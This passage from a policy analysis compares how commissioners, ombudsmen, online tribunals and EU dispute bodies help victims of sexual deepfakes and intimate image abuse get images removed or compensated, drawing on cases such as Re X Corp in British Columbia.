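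In 2024, eSafety and X disputed whether a removal order could apply outside Australia. After a man stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church, eSafety ordered X to remove videos of the attack. X used geofencing, which blocked the videos in Australia but left them visible elsewhere. eSafety argued that this was not enough, partly because Australians could get round the block with a virtual private network. The Federal Court granted a temporary order to hide the videos worldwide but refused to extend it in May 2024, mainly because it thought one country should not decide what people in other countries may see. eSafety dropped the case the next month.

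### South Korea: the state does the searching

In Singapore the victim has to find the material, or at least describe it well enough for the Commission to act. In South Korea she can hand that work to the Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center, which a public institute runs under the gender equality ministry and which has done this work since 2018. She gives the staff the picture or the links she knows about, and they search pornographic sites, social media and search engines, partly with software that compares images. They ask each site to delete what they find and keep checking for new copies. They also collect evidence for the police and refer her for counselling and legal help.

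The centre cannot order anything itself, but online services must act without delay on reports from designated bodies such as the centre. If a foreign site refuses, the centre can refer it to the country's content regulator, which can have internet providers block it. The law also lets the state recover its deletion costs from the offender, so the victim does not pay even when the work goes on for years.

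In 2024 the centre helped 10,305 people and handled about 300,000 deletions, or 29 for every person helped. That is nearly three times the average of 10.9 images per woman at the British helpline, although the two organisations do not count in the same way. The number of people who sought its help over sexual deepfakes and other edited images rose from 423 in 2023 to 1,384 in 2024, and more than nine in ten of them were under 30.

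A Korean victim gives up some privacy, because she has to let strangers see the picture and the centre needs to keep something to search with, whereas StopNCII.org never receives the picture. The centre's help may not be worth that loss of privacy for a woman with one image on one platform. It very probably is for someone whose picture is on 40 sites, since she would otherwise have to look at the pictures on all 40 sites herself.

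### What a case costs

Only rough comparisons are possible, because the three bodies do different jobs and publish different figures.

| | Singapore | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseload | Over 500 reports in the first two months of 2026 operations | 9,060 reports of intimate image abuse, 2022–23 | 10,305 people helped, about 300,000 deletions, 2024 |
| Resources | – | Base funding of A$42.5 million a year from 2023 | About 40 staff |
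| Rough cost per case | – | Under A$4,700 per report | About 230,000 won (US$170) in wages per person, if a worker costs 60 million won a year |

The Australian figure is an upper limit because it assigns eSafety's whole budget to intimate images, though the budget also pays for its other complaint schemes, industry regulation and work in schools. If a quarter of the budget went to intimate image reports, each would cost about A$1,200. The Korean figure leaves out rent, software and management and relies on an assumed wage, so the true cost could easily be twice as high. Singapore's launch documents give neither a budget nor a staff number.

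Even with these allowances, a public body probably handles a case for much less than a lawsuit costs. Offlimits' interim order against Grok very probably cost well over €2,000, even though it was quick. But the Korean cost is low partly because workloads are heavy. Forty people handle 300,000 deletions a year, or about 30 each per working day, on top of talking to victims.

### State power over speech

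A commissioner who can order removal quickly and without a hearing can also remove content that should stay up. Singapore's MPs raised this concern while debating the online harms bill for more than eight hours, according to Viet Nam News' *Singapore Parliament passes online harms bill*. Rahayu Mahzam replied for the government that the Commission must be fair, consistent and accountable through due process (*Second reading Closing Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam*, 2025).

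The act gives some cause for concern. The minister appoints the Commissioner and can give the Commissioner directions "of a general or special character", a phrase whose ordinary meaning could include an instruction about a single case. The minister also appoints the panel that hears appeals. The definition of harassment is broad and includes insulting material likely to cause distress, which would cover plenty of political criticism.

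A government agency cannot report material as a victim, though it can help a person who does. For two of the harms still to come, false statements and statements that damage a reputation, the Commissioner can generally order only that a reply appear beside the post, not that the post be removed. The main exception is for false claims that someone endorses a business or investment, which would cover AI-generated videos of celebrities appearing to recommend a scam.

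Anyone who receives a direction has 14 days to ask the Commissioner to reconsider it, for free. The victim can do the same if the Commissioner refuses to act, and so can the person whose post a platform had to block. Either side then has another 14 days to appeal to an independent panel, for a fee of S$200. The panel currently has six members, including lawyers, a psychiatrist and a psychologist. Its decision is final under the act.

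The direction normally stays in force throughout this process. That protects the victim from an abuser who appeals to buy time, but a wrongly removed post may stay down for weeks, because the act sets no deadline for the reconsideration beyond a "reasonable time". The poster may not know whom to complain to, because the act's rules on directions do not require anyone to tell him when a direction goes to the platform.

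Informal requests are harder to challenge because, if the Commission asks a platform to remove a post and the platform agrees, there is no direction to review. In February 2025, Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal decided that an "informal" eSafety message to X about a post was in substance a removal notice, so the woman who wrote the post could contest it. Commissioners will keep preferring informal requests because they are quick. Logging each request and telling the poster about it afterwards is the safeguard that would burden victims least.

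In July 2025 Australia's tribunal also set aside a formal notice from eSafety ordering X to remove a Canadian campaigner's post that insulted a transgender man. The law on adult abuse requires a likely intention to cause serious harm, which the tribunal did not find in the post. The appeal took more than a year. It would have been harder to win in Singapore, where distress is enough.

These disputes have little to do with sexual deepfakes, since both Australian posts were about contested political questions. A commissioner limited to intimate images would be almost as useful to victims of sexual deepfakes and attract much less of this criticism. But such a commissioner could not help people whose abusers use cloned voices or non-sexual fake videos, which is a strong reason for a wider remit. Singapore's choice to start with the clearest harms is a sensible way to test the safeguards before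 the Commission takes on defamation.

### Foreign sites and growing caseloads

Singapore's act avoids the dispute over worldwide removal that eSafety lost. Its directions can go to people and companies anywhere in the world, but they normally require only that people in Singapore cannot see the material. This is easier to defend in court and for a foreign company to accept, but a victim's cousin in Malaysia or employer in London can still open the page. The argument against worldwide removal is weaker for sexual deepfakes than it was for the stabbing videos, because many countries treat those videos as news, while a growing number treat fake nudes as a crime. A platform whose own rules prohibit the image has no good reason to leave it up abroad, and the Commission could ask the platform to delete it entirely even when ordering only a local block.

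Caseloads may be the more serious problem. The Korean centre helped 1,315 people in 2018 and almost eight times as many in 2024. In Australia, reports of intimate image abuse more than doubled, from 4,169 in 2021–22 to 9,060 in 2022–23. Some of that growth is good news because it means more victims know where to go. But how quickly a commissioner can act depends on staffing, and cheap nudification tools can increase the number of images while the budget stays the same.

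At the present rate, Singapore's Commission would receive about 3,000 reports a year, which seems manageable. The eight remaining harms will add to that, and most of them take longer to assess than a nude image. Unless the Commission keeps a separate queue for images, the slow cases will delay the urgent ones. The act allows the Commissioner to dismiss frivolous reports and to refuse reports from persistent offenders for up to three years, with no right of appeal. That helps with nuisance complaints, but genuine reports to the Commission will fall only if platforms deal with more of them themselves, as Tong hopes. Their best reason to do so is that the Commission acts quickly when they don't.

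## Ombudsmen as a route to redress

An ombudsman is an independent body that decides whether a company treated a person fairly, whereas a commissioner decides whether an image should come down. The person complains to the company first. If the company refuses or takes too long, the ombudsman reviews the complaint for free and decides what would be fair, which can go further than the law requires. The industry pays through a levy, a fee for each case, or both.

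| | Platform's own appeal | Ombudsman | Commissioner | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's staff or software | An independent official | A public official | A judge |
| Question | Did the post break the company's rules? | Did the company treat this person fairly? | Does the material meet a legal definition of harm? | Did the defendant break the law? |
| Who has to act | The company | The company | The uploader, the platform, sometimes internet providers | Anyone the claimant can name and serve |
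| Usual result | Removal or restoration | Payment or correction by the company | Removal | Damages or an injunction |
| Cost to the victim | None | None | None | Court fees, usually a lawyer |

Britain, Canada and Australia have considered an ombudsman for online platforms, but none appears to have created one. The best evidence on how one might work comes from banking.

### A scam claim in Britain

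Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice, rings her mother and asks for £6,000 for an emergency. The mother sends the money by bank transfer. If the bank refuses a refund, the mother can complain. The bank has up to eight weeks to give a final answer, according to Swift Money's *Financial Ombudsman Service*, a commercial guide. After that she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up to settle disputes between financial firms and their customers.

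An investigator at the Financial Ombudsman Service looks at both sides' evidence and proposes an outcome. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision. The bank must comply if the mother accepts that decision, and she can still sue if she rejects it. The service can award up to £455,000 for events since April 2019.

The ombudsman decides only what the bank should have done, such as whether it should have questioned an unusual payment, and the fraudster is not involved. The scheme compensates the person whom the cloned voice deceived. The daughter whose voice was cloned has no claim, because she lost no money and the payment did not come from her account.

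About 20,000 of the 31,300 fraud complaints that the Financial Ombudsman Service received in 2025 came from people who had authorised a payment as part of a scam. Independent review can change the outcome for such people. Eastern Eye's *Monzo wrongly rejected over 1,000 fraud complaints last year, data suggests* reports that the ombudsman overturned the digital bank's decision in 34% of the 3,372 fraud cases its customers had brought. People with strong cases are more likely to complain, so Monzo's error rate across all claims was probably lower.

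Since April 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) has charged firms £680 a case, on top of an £86 million levy on the industry. In the year to March 2026 it resolved 46% of cases within three months and 77% within six, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). Those figures exclude the eight weeks a bank has to respond to a complaint first. They also exclude complaints about commission on car loans, many of which were waiting for legal and regulatory questions to be settled. The average case cost £1,175.

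### The rule that settles most claims

Most scam victims don't need the ombudsman. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer. In the year to March 2026, firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost to covered scams in the rule's first year. The trade body UK Finance put the rate for 2024 at 65%. Fraud complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service fell by 14% in 2025/26, which it attributes partly to the reimbursement rules.

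A fixed reimbursement rule settles ordinary cases in days, while the ombudsman takes months to resolve disputed refusals. For intimate images, the nearest equivalent of that rule is a removal deadline. American victims have such a deadline but no independent review, because the FTC does not rule on individual images.

### What carries over to image abuse

Several features of an ombudsman scheme would suit victims of sexual deepfakes well. Victims would not need a lawyer or the uploader's name, and the ombudsman could ask the platform for records that they cannot see. The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its decisions without naming the consumer, so a victim using a similar scheme would not have to fight for anonymity as the women suing xAI did.

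The case fee would give platforms a reason to handle reports carefully. If one in 20 people whose reports a platform rejects went to the ombudsman, at £680 a case, each rejection would cost the platform £34 on average, far more than a second look by a moderator. But a bank pays the fee even when it wins. On the same terms, a platform would often save money by deleting a doubtful post instead of defending it, which adds to the incentive to remove too much.

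A bank's customer has an account with the bank, but a deepfake victim may never have joined the platform that hosts her picture, so the scheme would have to accept complaints from anyone shown in the content. Banks also cannot simply ignore the ombudsman, because they need authorisation to operate in Britain. The operator of a nudification tool in Minsk needs no British licence and would pay neither the fee nor the award.

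Unlike a refund dispute, a dispute over an image involves a third party, the uploader, who may have a legitimate objection to its removal. A late refund still returns the lost money, but removing an image late does not undo the fact that people have already seen it.

Money is a smaller obstacle. If a British ombudsman received 9,060 cases a year, the number of intimate image abuse reports made to eSafety in 2022–23, and each cost as much as a financial ombudsman case, the total would be about £10.6 million. A fee of £680 per case would cover £6.2 million of that.

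Queues are a more serious worry, because other people's complaints can delay urgent ones. The Financial Ombudsman Service had 157,990 cases waiting in March 2026, and more than half of them, mostly car-loan complaints, could not move forward. Two years ago, claims companies and other paid representatives brought half its new cases. After it began charging them in April 2025, complaints about unaffordable lending fell from 71,682 to 24,975 a year. A platform ombudsman would probably attract bulk complaints too, from businesses and influencers who had lost accounts or advertising income.

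An ombudsman's test of fairness would also affect whether victims get redress. A bill that British ministers introduced in May 2026 would require the financial ombudsman to find that a firm acted fairly if it followed the regulator's rules as intended. Under a similar rule for platforms, a company that had followed Ofcom's codes might owe nothing to a woman even if it had left an abusive AI-generated picture of her online for a week.

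### Britain's refusal

In December 2021 the joint parliamentary committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill recommended creating an Online Safety Ombudsman. People could have complained to it about higher-risk services after exhausting the company's own complaints process, if they had suffered serious or sustained harm or the company had repeatedly taken down their posts. Companies would therefore have paid for wrongful removals as well as for ignored reports. But under the proposal only a service's users could complain, which on a strict reading would exclude a girl whose classmates share a fake of her on an app she has never joined.

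Ministers refused to set up an ombudsman in March 2022. They argued that ombudsmen were "relatively untested in areas of non-financial harm", that complaints would be complex and that compensation would not usually be appropriate. According to the UK Government's *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022), they also feared that an ombudsman would discourage companies from taking responsibility, and that starting one alongside the new regime would burden companies and confuse users.

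Britain already had ombudsmen for health care and social housing, where the harm is often distress or injury, so the point about non-financial harm is weak. Victims of intimate image abuse also need compensation. The case fee makes a badly handled complaint more expensive, which counters the fear about responsibility. The concern about timing was the strongest argument, but it has become much weaker since the duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025.

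The government pointed complainants to the courts. A user whose post a platform wrongly removes can sue for breach of contract, but a victim without an account has no contract with it. Ministers left open reconsidering the question when they review the act. Parliament also gave them the power to make the largest platforms take part in out-of-court dispute resolution, but they do not appear to have used it.

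The refusal left a gap for individuals, because Ofcom does not act on their complaints. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety super-complaints and other developments* (2024) reports that MPs on the Public Accounts Committee questioned how Ofcom would manage public expectations about this. Organisations can bring "super-complaints" to Ofcom about systemic problems, but Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) explains that individuals cannot, and that nobody can bring one about a single piece of content. In March 2025 the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee called for a body like eSafety, which is closer to a commissioner than an ombudsman, to help individuals.

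### Australia's proposal

Australia's competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), recommended in 2019 that platforms meet minimum standards for complaint handling and that an ombudsman handle disputes they fail to settle. It was concerned more with scams and businesses' disputes with platforms than with intimate images, which eSafety already dealt with. It repeated the recommendation in 2022. The government supported it in principle in December 2023 but began by asking the industry to write voluntary standards for handling complaints. Voluntary standards cost the government little, but they leave each company to judge complaints about its own decisions.

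### Canada's ombudsperson

In 2022, a group of experts advised the Canadian government on online safety. Some of them wanted an ombudsperson who would rule on complaints that platforms had rejected and could have content removed, according to the Government of Canada's *Summary of Session Four*. Others doubted that any such body could handle the volume of complaints, and suggested limiting it to illegal content and requiring people to complain to the platform first. By the last session, the experts were recommending an ombudsperson independent of government, platforms and police, who would advise victims and help them file complaints (the Government of Canada's *Concluding Workshop Summary*).

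The government followed the later advice in Bill C-63, which it introduced in February 2024. Under Parliament of Canada's *C-63*, a Digital Safety Ombudsperson would have supported users and advocated for the public interest, while a separate Digital Safety Commission enforced the law. The ombudsperson would not have decided complaints, so the post was closer to a victims' advocate than an ombudsman. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

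Its successor, Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, has no ombudsperson. privacylawyer.ca (2026) describes the change as streamlining that leaves one very powerful Commission. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) gives the Commission the job of supporting victims and sorting their complaints.

A regulator that has to weigh a victim's account against the uploader's cannot also take her side, though one office is simpler for her than two. Emily Laidlaw, a legal scholar who advised the government, says in National Magazine's *Canada's digital safety balancing act* that her group had a strong consensus for an independent ombudsperson. The bill requires each social media company to provide a "resource person" to hear users' concerns, according to Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act* (2026). That person would answer to the company, and some of the 2022 experts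 had already doubted that an internal ombudsperson would be independent.

### An emergency track

An ombudsman working at the usual pace is too slow to help get an image removed. The Financial Ombudsman Service processes 97% of enquiries within five working days, which is fast for its field. If a picture's daily views halve every 24 hours, nearly all its views will have happened by then, though the case has barely begun. The Service's staff can prioritise vulnerable customers, but the queue lasts months, so even priority treatment is unlikely to produce an answer within hours.

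The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) shows what an emergency track could look like, although it gives the power to a commission rather than an ombudsman. Under the bill, anyone in Canada can complain about an intimate image, including a realistic AI-generated one, after making their "best efforts" to get the platform to act. The Commission makes an initial assessment and dismisses complaints that are frivolous, made in bad faith or already covered by another complaint. Otherwise, it must order the platform to hide the image without delay. The complainant and the uploader make their arguments only after that order, and the image stays hidden until the Commission decides.

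If the platform takes 24 hours to refuse, the Commission takes another 24 for its initial assessment, and the platform takes six to comply, the image comes down 54 hours after the victim reports it. That would prevent about 21% of the views it would otherwise have received after her report. This estimate is probably optimistic, because she must also ask the platform to reconsider before she can complain to the Commission, and the bill sets no time limit for the initial assessment. The bill also excludes private messaging and requires platforms to hide the image only from people in Canada.

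The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Debate there has centred on a ban on accounts for under-16s and on the definition of hate speech.

A British ombudsman could have a similar power, but it would have to drop the eight weeks that firms get to answer a complaint, and it would then be doing a commissioner's job. Its slower procedure suits a later claim for compensation. If a platform left a picture up for nine days after receiving a valid report, the ombudsman could establish that from the company's records and order it to pay the victim for the delay, even if nobody ever identified the uploader.

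## Online tribunals and out-of-court dispute bodies

An ombudsman judges how a company treated a complainant. An online tribunal decides legal claims as a court does, but people apply, argue and receive the decision online. The Canadian province of British Columbia opened the Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2016, mainly for small debts, disputes in apartment buildings and car accidents. Since 29 January 2024 it has also decided claims about intimate images. The European Union relies on certified dispute bodies whose decisions do not bind platforms.

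British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act covers sharing intimate images and threatening to share them, and the BC Government confirms that it includes AI-generated deepfakes. The lawyer Lee (2026) explains in *Sharing Someone's Intimate Images in B.C. Now Costs Up to $75,000* that nearly nude images count and the victim's face need not be visible. The American removal duty is narrower on both points. The Act would probably cover many of the Grok bikini pictures, but it would not cover a cloned voice or a fake video of someone shouting a slur.

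### From questionnaire to order

A woman whose ex-partner has made a fake nude of her and threatens to post it can start with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous online questionnaire. Depending on her answers, it gives her legal information, message templates and the right application form. In the year to March 2025, people used the intimate image version 1,115 times and filed 222 claims, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*. Some of those who didn't file may have solved the problem with a template letter, and some may have given up.

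Once she applies, a case manager explains the next steps and helps her assemble her evidence, such as screenshots, links and the ex-partner's messages. In most disputes the staff first encourage both sides to settle, but they skip this stage for intimate images so she doesn't have to bargain with the man who is threatening her. The case managers on these claims have training in online abuse and trauma. They can text with young applicants, and the website has a button for leaving the page quickly.

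The ex-partner gets notice of the claim and a chance to reply. A tribunal member, acting as judge, normally decides from the written material but can hold a hearing by video. The decision is binding, and courts can enforce it like one of their own orders. A victim who doesn't know who posted her picture can still ask for its removal, but she needs a name to claim damages from the person responsible.

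If she wins, the member issues a protection order. The order can require people and platforms to remove the image and delete their copies, and search engines to de-index it.

The victim has to send the tribunal's order to each platform herself, although the Intimate Images Protection Service, a provincial support service, will help her. Singapore's Commission, by contrast, sends its own directions. If a platform does nothing about the tribunal's order, a victim who wants it penalised must prove that it received the order, so she should keep a dated copy of every message.

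A victim pays nothing to apply for a protection order or to ask the tribunal to penalise someone who disobeys one. The tribunal charges fees for damages claims, but people with low incomes can ask it to waive them.

### How long it takes

In 2024/25 the tribunal closed intimate image claims in 58 days on average (median 42), against 277 days for all disputes. That is far quicker than a trial in the English county court, but slower than the 35 days Offlimits needed for its interim order against Grok. It is also much too slow to affect the first wave of views. Even if a picture's daily views take 24 hours to halve, practically all of them happen within two weeks. A protection order is more useful against a threat the abuser has not carried out, a page that keeps appearing in searches for the victim's name, or an image that people keep reposting.

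The 58-day average probably makes the tribunal look faster than it was, because it covers only closed claims and leaves out time on hold. The tribunal closed 148 intimate image claims that year, while the number still open rose from 46 to 120. If that number rose steadily, about 83 claims were open on a typical day, or roughly 30,000 days of waiting over the year. The closed claims account for about 8,600 of those days. Most of the rest must belong to the 120 claims still open, an average of about 180 days each. That average would be lower if the backlog built up late in the year, but some victims clearly waited much longer than 58 days.

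The tribunal then reduced its backlog for a while. By March 2026 it had resolved 389 of the 486 submissions received since the act took effect, according to the BC Government. Combined with the annual report's totals, these figures imply that about 196 claims arrived in the year after March 2025 and the tribunal closed about 219, despite a staff strike from 22 September to 27 October 2025. The tribunal closed about 55% fewer disputes of all kinds that October than usual, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025).

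Demand has since risen. The Civil Resolution Tribunal received 48 new intimate image claims of all kinds in one month around the middle of 2026 and 33 the next month, compared with about 17 a month in the year to March 2026. The higher damages limit, which took effect that March, probably explains only part of the rise, because 57 of the 81 new claims were for protection orders. The tribunal had 131 intimate image claims open at the end of the second month, up from 97 in March.

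### What "resolved" covers here

As with the commissioners' figures, "resolved" means that a case has ended, which may or may not mean that the image came down.

| | All intimate image claims, 2024/25 | Protection orders only, two months in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New | 222 | 57 |
| Closed | 148 | 44 |
| – by final decision | 102 | 17 |
| – withdrawn or settled | 43 | 21 |
| – because someone did not respond or comply | 1 | 6 |
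| – refused or other | 2 | 0 |
| Open at the end | 120 | 85 |

The tribunal does not report how many of its final decisions granted an order. Withdrawals made up nearly half of closures in mid-2026, but they can reflect good or bad outcomes. A victim may withdraw because the platform has already removed the image, because a blackmailer has stopped contacting her, or because the process exhausted her. The tribunal surveys its users, but in 2024/25 it excluded intimate image claimants while it developed a separate survey for them.

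The tribunal spent C$14.6 million and closed 6,928 disputes, an average of C$2,109 each. About C$1,290 of that average went on work directly related to disputes and the rest on overheads. The tribunal cannot separate the cost by type of claim, but reports that intimate image claims cost more because it had to write new forms and train staff for them. The average is close to the £1,175 per case at Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service. A province building such a tribunal from nothing would pay far more for each image claim, since British Columbia receives only a few hundred a year.

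### Awards

Until 18 March 2026, the tribunal could award no more than C$5,000 for intimate image abuse. In the first case, the member found that such claims are worth "considerably more", according to BC Injury Law's *Intimate Image Claims Worth "Considerably More" Than $5,000*. The limit was therefore in effect almost a fixed award. It is now C$75,000, more than twice the Provincial Court's limit of C$35,000. The province's Supreme Court has no limit.

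Three awards since then show how the tribunal has begun to use the range:

| Reported | Award | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | C$20,000 | A man repeatedly posted videos he had taken of a near stranger |
| August 2026 | C$50,000 | A man sent a former partner's pictures to users of an internet forum |
| December 2026 | C$75,000 | A man shared a woman's images, then demanded money to remove them |

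The first comes from Steacy (2026), in *Man ordered to pay $20K in damages for sharing woman's intimate images*, and the last from The Canadian Press' *Man ordered to pay $75,000 after threatening B.C. woman with intimate images* (2026). Ali (2026) reports in *B.C. woman fights for $50K in intimate image case against her ex* that the man in the August case admitted sharing the pictures but argued that he had not meant them to go online. He had sent them only in private messages, but at least twelve of them spread and one post drew more than 30,000 views, according to Lee. The tribunal held him responsible. In British Columbia, the same reasoning could apply to a boy who sends a fake nude to one friend, whereas American lawyers still dispute whether a private message counts as publication.

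These three cases are a poor guide to the typical award. Over two months in mid-2026, the tribunal made 16 damages decisions, including those against people who did not respond, and few reached the news. Since March, it has not had to publish damages decisions. This protects victims, who could be recognised from the details even if unnamed. But it also makes it hard for later victims to know what to ask for, and for anyone to check whether similar cases get similar results. Publishing the amount and a two-line summary of each case would largely solve both problems.

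### Re X Corp.

The hardest test of a protection order has been a dispute between X and a woman the tribunal calls TR. X blocked her picture in Canada but would not delete it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The tribunal orders platforms to remove and delete the image |
| 8 April 2025 | TR applies for a penalty against X |
| By 14 April 2025 | X has the order and geofences a post with the image, hiding it from users in Canada |
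| 23 April to 9 June 2025 | X geofences more posts as TR reports them |
| 16 July 2025 | X responds to the application, after TR has had trouble serving it |
| 4 September 2025 | The tribunal penalises X C$100,000 |
| November 2025 | X asks the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that decision |
| 2 November 2026 | The tribunal refuses TR a second penalty |

X's main argument was that a province's authority ends at its borders, so the order could require only geofencing. In *Re X Corp*, Regehr (2025), the vice chair who heard the case, replied that this was really a challenge to the act itself. The tribunal has no power to decide whether a law is constitutional, so Regehr had to presume that the act was. Regehr then found that X had not removed the image as ordered.

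Regehr gave X little credit for geofencing the picture. Canadians can get around the block with a virtual private network, and TR still knows that most of the world can see it. X gave no reason for geofencing the picture instead of deleting it, even though it deletes posts that break its own rules.

The decision also shows the limits of the penalty. An organisation can owe up to C$5,000 a day, but no more than C$100,000 per order, a cap it reaches in 20 days at the maximum rate. Without the cap, X would have owed C$460,000 for its 92 days of not complying. After reaching the cap, a company owes nothing more for leaving the image up unless the victim applies again and wins. She has little financial reason to do so, because the penalty goes to the provincial government.

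TR asked for payment for her time and got none. The rules allow it only in extraordinary circumstances, and she had used AI to help write her reply, which quoted paragraph 150 of a judgment that has 124 paragraphs. X had a lawyer. The tribunal is designed for people who represent themselves, and its case managers can help a victim describe what happened to her, but this does not prepare her to argue constitutional law against a large company.

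The case does contain one good safeguard. The original order covered several images, and when someone outside the dispute asked Regehr to reconsider one of them, he cancelled the order and reissued it without that image. Someone with a legitimate objection could therefore get the order corrected without the other images going back online while the tribunal considered the objection.

In November 2025 X went to court, arguing that it had "promptly complied" by blocking the image in Canada (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she was "deeply disturbed" by the challenge (BC Government, 2025).

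### The second decision

TR meanwhile applied for another C$100,000. This time X gave much fuller evidence, including an American legal expert's opinion that the image would be lawful in the United States and that courts there have refused to enforce Canadian orders about online speech. Regehr reconsidered the question and found that X had still not obeyed the order's strict terms, but had made "every reasonable effort" by geofencing, so he dismissed the application, as Steacy (2026) reports in *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform*.

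News reports differ on what happened to the first penalty. The Canadian Press reported in November 2026 that Regehr was "reversing the fine". Steacy, who quotes more of the decision, describes only the refusal of an additional penalty and notes that no court ruling on the first one has appeared. Her account fits the procedure better, since X had challenged the first penalty in the Supreme Court. The first penalty therefore probably still stands while that case continues, though Regehr's change of mind has weakened it.

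X also asked the tribunal to order TR to pay X's legal fees, about US$119,000. Regehr refused, partly because such an order could deter other victims. Even so, a woman considering a penalty claim now knows that the company may seek that much from her.

In November 2026, about 20 months after the order, the image was still on X outside Canada and various accounts were still posting it. X geofences each post only once TR reports it, so she has to keep searching for the image. This is the weakest point in the finding that X did everything reasonable, because X takes part in StopNCII.org's hash matching. A company that already has the image and is under a tribunal order could look for copies itself and block them in Canada without interfering with other countries' laws. TR objected only to geofencing itself, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether X should also find the copies.

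### Should a removal order apply worldwide?

The second decision was based on comity, the principle that countries should respect each other's authority and interpret their own laws accordingly. If British Columbia can make an American company delete a picture worldwide, a government that bans pictures of women without headscarves can try the same. Companies would face pressure to follow the strictest country's rules.

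In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order in *Equustek*, a trademark and trade secrets dispute, that made Google remove a company's sites from search results worldwide. Google then persuaded a US court that the order conflicted with US law. Techdirt's *X And Canada Fight Over Takedowns And They're Both Wrong* argues that the two countries never resolved the conflict because companies usually comply instead of fighting each order.

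Regehr distinguished that case in 2025 because the Google order came from a court's general power to prevent injustice, whereas the tribunal has only the powers that a provincial statute gives it. The Supreme Court of British Columbia first made the Google order, so a victim who can afford to go there may have a better chance of a worldwide order than one who uses the free tribunal. In the Austrian politician's case against Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice left national courts free to order worldwide removal within the limits of international law.

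British Columbia's Court of Appeal held that the province's privacy law applies to Clearview, an American company that built a facial recognition database from pictures online, because its connection with the province is "substantial, not incidental" (BLG (2026)). This helps victims because foreign companies cannot easily claim that provincial law does not apply to them. The ruling does not settle X's objection, which is about how far an order may go once the law applies.

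The comity argument seems weaker for intimate images than for most speech. No American law requires X to keep TR's picture online, so the company could delete it without breaking any rule at home. Still, the tribunal cannot make an exception only for sympathetic cases. If the legal test is whether an order has effects abroad, an order about a stolen nude fails it just as an order about a political video does.

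TR may have a better route in the United States. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not limit removal requests to Americans, and a platform that deletes a picture to comply with it normally deletes it for everyone. But the act defines intimate images more narrowly than British Columbia does, and the expert's opinion that TR's picture is lawful in the United States suggests that it might not qualify. For victims whose pictures clearly qualify, it makes sense to request removal under the act before going to the tribunal.

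### Europe's certified dispute bodies

In the European Union, Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets people take a platform's moderation decision to an out-of-court dispute body. Uploaders can challenge the removal of their posts, and people who reported content can challenge a decision to leave it up. A victim can go to a dispute body without first completing the platform's own appeal, and she can still sue.

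The regulator in the country where a dispute body is based certifies it for up to five years and can renew the certificate. The body must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and its staff's pay must not depend on the outcome of cases. It must also have expertise in the content or law it handles, publish fair rules and work online. Once certified, it can take cases from anywhere in the EU. One of the best known, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, began work in late 2024 with disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. The trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board provided its start-up money. Another, User Rights, is in Berlin.

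Platforms pay most of the cost of out-of-court disputes. If the user wins, the platform pays the dispute body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user does not have to pay the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith. Dispute bodies must be free or nearly free for users. At its launch, Appeals Centre Europe charged platforms €95 a case and users €5, and refunded the €5 to users who won.

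That fee gives platforms a much weaker reason to handle reports carefully than Britain's ombudsman fee gives banks. If we again assume that one in 20 refused reports leads to a complaint, a €95 fee adds less than €5 to the average cost of a refusal, compared with £34 at the ombudsman's rate. Having a moderator check a report a second time might easily cost €5.

A body normally has 90 days from receiving a complaint to decide, and can take up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision is not binding. Platforms must deal with the body in good faith, but they can refuse to take part if another body has already resolved the same dispute.

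### Caseloads and reversals

Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. Only about a third were within its remit, and it had decided about 1,500. More than three quarters of those decisions went against the platform. Many were default decisions, which the Centre made in the user's favour because the platform had not handed over the disputed post, so they do not show that the platform had judged the content wrongly.

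According to the European Commission, the certified bodies together reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The error rate among all platform decisions is probably much lower, as it is with the bank complaints that reach Britain's ombudsman. Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year in the EU, so these bodies review only a tiny share of them.

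Both totals combine uploaders who want a post restored with people who want one removed, so the 52% figure doesn't show how likely a victim of a sexual deepfake is to succeed. The bodies could fix this by reporting results for the two groups separately, with intimate images as their own category.

The Digital Services Act requires each platform to publish the number of disputes that went to out-of-court dispute bodies, the median time they took and the share of decisions it carried out. These figures are useful, but platforms are reporting on their own compliance. A single percentage can also hide how a platform handles abusive images. If most of its disputes are about accounts, a platform that restores every wrongly suspended account but ignores every decision to remove an image could still report a high rate.

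### A victim whose report the platform refused

Suppose a platform refuses a woman's report of a sexual deepfake because it considers the image a parody. She can send the refusal, the link and her explanation to a dispute body, which reviews the image and the platform's reasons. If the body agrees with her, it asks the platform to take the image down.

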